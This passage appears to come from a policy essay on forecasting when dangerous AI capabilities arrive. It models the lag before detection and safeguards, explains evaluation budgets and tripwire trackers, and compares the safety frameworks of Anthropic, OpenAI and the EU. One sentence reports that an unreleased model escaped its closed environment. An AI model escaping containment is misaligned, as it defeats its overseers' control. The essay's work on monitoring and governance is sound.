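Suppose evaluators test for the limiting component every six months, so they typically notice it about three months late, and the safeguards take another eight months. That makes 11 months in all. Suppose also that half of all comparable combinations arrive within *m* months, and that the hazard rate is constant. The chance that integration takes longer than *t* months is then

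*P*(*L* > *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

With a median lag of 12 months, there is about a 53 percent chance that the safeguards will be ready in time. With a median of 4 months, the chance is only 15 percent. The table shows how much faster testing and earlier preparation would help:

| Arrangement | Time needed | Ready in time, median lag 12 months | Ready in time, median lag 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 11 months | 53% | 15% |
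| Tests every month | 8.5 months | 61% | 23% |
| Tests every month, half the safeguards already built | 4.5 months | 77% | 46% |

To have a 90 percent chance of being ready, people would have to notice the component and prepare in less than two months at the longer median, and less than three weeks at the shorter one.

Lags more regular than a constant hazard rate implies would help only if they were usually longer than the time people need to prepare. For example, if lags were normally distributed with a standard deviation of two months, the chance of finishing 11 months of preparation in time would rise to 69 percent at the longer median but fall almost to zero at the shorter one.

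The five AI combinations with known dates for reliable integration each took at least 20 months, so an 11-month programme would have finished in time for all of them. But researchers often demonstrated components together within two to nine months, and an attacker may be satisfied with a system that works only occasionally. In hacking, the first expert-level successes came 12 months before a model completed The Last Ones, so a programme started at those first successes would have finished one month early. A programme started when models solved half of the expert-level challenges would have finished about ten months late.

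### Delays in noticing

Evaluators may also miss a component that has already arrived. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled this by placing AI systems and tests on a single scale of danger. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance that evaluators have noticed a system passing the threshold *y*\* by the time its true level is *y* is

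1 − *e*^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. In one illustration the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems rise by one point per time step. A sensitive set of tests reveals the crossing after half a step on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity takes about 1.5 steps when it works, and misses the crossing almost 10 percent of the time.

The weaker set does much worse if evaluators have few tests above level 6, missing the crossing 40 percent of the time because they have little chance to correct an early miss. Evaluators therefore need tests well beyond the pass mark, even though no current system can pass them. The model leaves out false positives and measures delay in steps of AI progress instead of months.

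Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluations on a limited budget every three months from 2025 to 2030, with time horizons doubling every seven months. In the data he used, a task that takes a person twice as long also costs about twice as much to test. An ideal evaluation would range from tasks the system passes 90 percent of the time to those it passes 10 percent of the time, but evaluators short of money drop the hardest tasks first. Under these assumptions, the longest tasks use up most of the budget, and halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task evaluators can afford.

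Bova compared two ways of scoring the results, with an alarm set at a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours of human work. The first fits a curve like METR's and reads the horizon from it. The second adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, weighting harder levels more, which is closer to how most benchmarks work. The fitted curve triggered the alarm on time even with a much smaller budget. The weighted score triggered it late unless the budget was almost complete, and often never did, because a system gets no points for tasks that nobody runs.

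The simulation favours the fitted curve because the simulated systems follow the same kind of curve. If a long task requires an ability that shorter tasks don't, extrapolating from the shorter ones could be misleading. Progress has also sped up. During a three-month delay, the time horizon grows by about 35 percent if it doubles every seven months, but by 78 percent if it doubles every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November 2026.

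### How a tracker would run

A tracker starts with a harmful capability and works backwards to its components. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) proposes six capabilities as tripwires. A company promises in advance that if a model has a tripwire capability, specific safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

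Karnofsky chose capabilities that might appear fairly soon and that evaluators could test. For each one, there also had to be a plausible way it could cause tens of billions of dollars or more in damage. The capabilities also had to require safeguards that are hard to build, such as security good enough to stop a determined attacker from stealing a model's weights.

For each tripwire he describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run in practice. In biology, the test might be whether an AI system can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper tests of the component abilities a model needs to pass the limit eval. Once a model passes all of these component tests, evaluators have to run the limit eval.

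Once they have a list of components and pass marks for each route, the people running a tracker would agree in advance what each result will lead to. A simple plan might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Every route lacks several components | Test every three months and adopt cheap safeguards |
| Some route lacks only one component | Test every month and start on safeguards that take long to build |
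| Some route has all its components | Test the complete task immediately and limit access to the model |
| A system completes the task | Keep the limits until the safeguards pass their own tests |

Starting the slow safeguards while one component is still missing lengthens the usable warning by the wait for that component. It also causes more false alarms, because the component may take years to arrive or turn out to be unnecessary.

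Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and recommend following several indicators in real time. But frequent testing can lower the quality of each test. In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three to six months after it finished a round of tests three days late while improving them. A tracker could combine quick automated tests with thorough ones at longer intervals. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release.

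Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway. At both companies, the people who decide also have a commercial interest in continuing. The European Commission's code suggests assigning risk monitoring to an executive who is not responsible for research or products, which would at least separate the person who reports a danger from the people whose work the report could disrupt.

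### Allowances for later integration

New tools and scaffolds can improve a model after it has been tested, so safety rules need a margin for later gains. These include gains from better elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", a numerical margin to allow for further scaling. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also omitted basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low, but the episode shows how hard it is to quantify future integration.

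Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The new policy relies on detailed risk arguments, published every three to six months, instead of a fixed margin. It also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, because the company thinks that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The change makes a timely warning less certain to lead to a pause.

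OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, High, which requires safeguards before a model is deployed, and Critical, which also requires them during development, so the warning has to come earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Requiring them this early protects against models that are dangerous before release, but it makes the deadline earlier by however long training and testing take.

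The European code comes closest to requiring a forecast like the one discussed here. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers based on what models can do. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

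Other parts of the code deal with integration more directly:

- The safety margin must allow for later improvements, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.
- A company's report on a model must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.
- The company must update the report if new tools or a new use in a larger system materially weaken its case that the risk is acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

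The code doesn't prescribe a forecasting method or the size of the margin. A company could meet the forecasting duty with a component list, a trend or expert judgement. The public may see only a summary of the forecasts, but the EU's AI Office receives them unredacted, so it could eventually compare them with what happened and find out which method works best.

### Objections

Even if most of a tracker's alarms are false, acting on them can be worthwhile, provided they come early enough. Suppose that preparing for a threat costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of damage if the safeguards are ready in time. If 14 percent of alarms are right, as in the earlier calculation for pairs of components, and the safeguards are always ready in time, preparing prevents an average of $140 million of damage per alarm. If the safeguards are ready in time for only 53 percent of the correct alarms, the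 average falls to $74 million, less than the cost of preparing.

A short list based on a particular threat should do better than 14 percent, and not every response is expensive. Karnofsky argues that companies can adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible, and need formal tripwires only for the expensive ones. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin, which is a lot of computing to spend on a series of false alarms. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore the tracker. Bova and colleagues warn that a company facing a deadline may instead dismiss a real warning as a false positive, then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Publishing the tracker's record of right and wrong alarms would make both problems easier to spot.

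Unreleased models are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't date a component they don't know about. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed the preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability, about a month before Astra was released. In the invented example, keeping the limiting component private for four months would reduce outsiders' chance of being ready from 53 to 42 percent.

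The company can still run a tracker, but other people need the results in time to prepare their own defences. Current disclosure rules only partly provide for this. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but only for risks from misaligned AI or automated research, so a jump in hacking ability alone would not count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, for some risks, to models used internally. Reporting component results confidentially to a government body would close much of this gap without revealing a company's plans to competitors.

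Such reports would also help address the last objection, that people could use a public list of missing components to decide what to build next. The danger varies by field. Developers already know that agents need to recover from errors and have commercial reasons to work on it, so they would learn almost nothing from seeing error recovery on the list. A precise account of which laboratory step most novices fail at could be much more useful to an attacker than to anyone else.

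If the list is secret, though, forecasters could change it later without anyone noticing. They can prevent this by giving the full list to a regulator and publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the text is unchanged. Outside experts would still have to review the full list, because a hash can't show whether a component is missing. Anthropic's policy is a partial example of this approach. The company can remove dangerous details from its public risk reports but must disclose that it has done so. If a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the removals prevent readers from judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.
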